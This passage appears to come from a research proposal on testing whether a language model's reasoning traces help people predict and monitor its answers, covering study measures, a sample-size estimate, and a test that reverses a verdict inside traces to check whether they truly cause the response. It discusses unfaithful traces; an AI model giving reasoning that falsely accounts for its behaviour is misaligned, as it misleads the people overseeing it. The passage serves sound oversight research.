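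For prediction, participants would say whether the model will answer or abstain on a reworded or related question. For monitoring, they would accept or reject each answer. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment on two styles of reasoning that used another possible measure, how often a user's feedback leads the model to correct a wrong answer. Researchers should also record how often participants look things up, since a trace that slightly improves their judgement but stops them from checking could do harm overall.

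The study would have to be much larger than the one by Palod and colleagues. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference in how often people accept wrong answers, it would need about 1,600 judgements of wrong answers in each group. If each person judged four wrong answers, that would be 400 people per group, but somewhat more would be needed because one person's judgements tend to be alike.

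To test whether the verdict affects the model's response, the researchers would reverse it inside each trace and let the model continue. If the model gave the same response after either verdict, the traces would be a false account of what caused its behaviour, even if participants could use them to predict that behaviour well.
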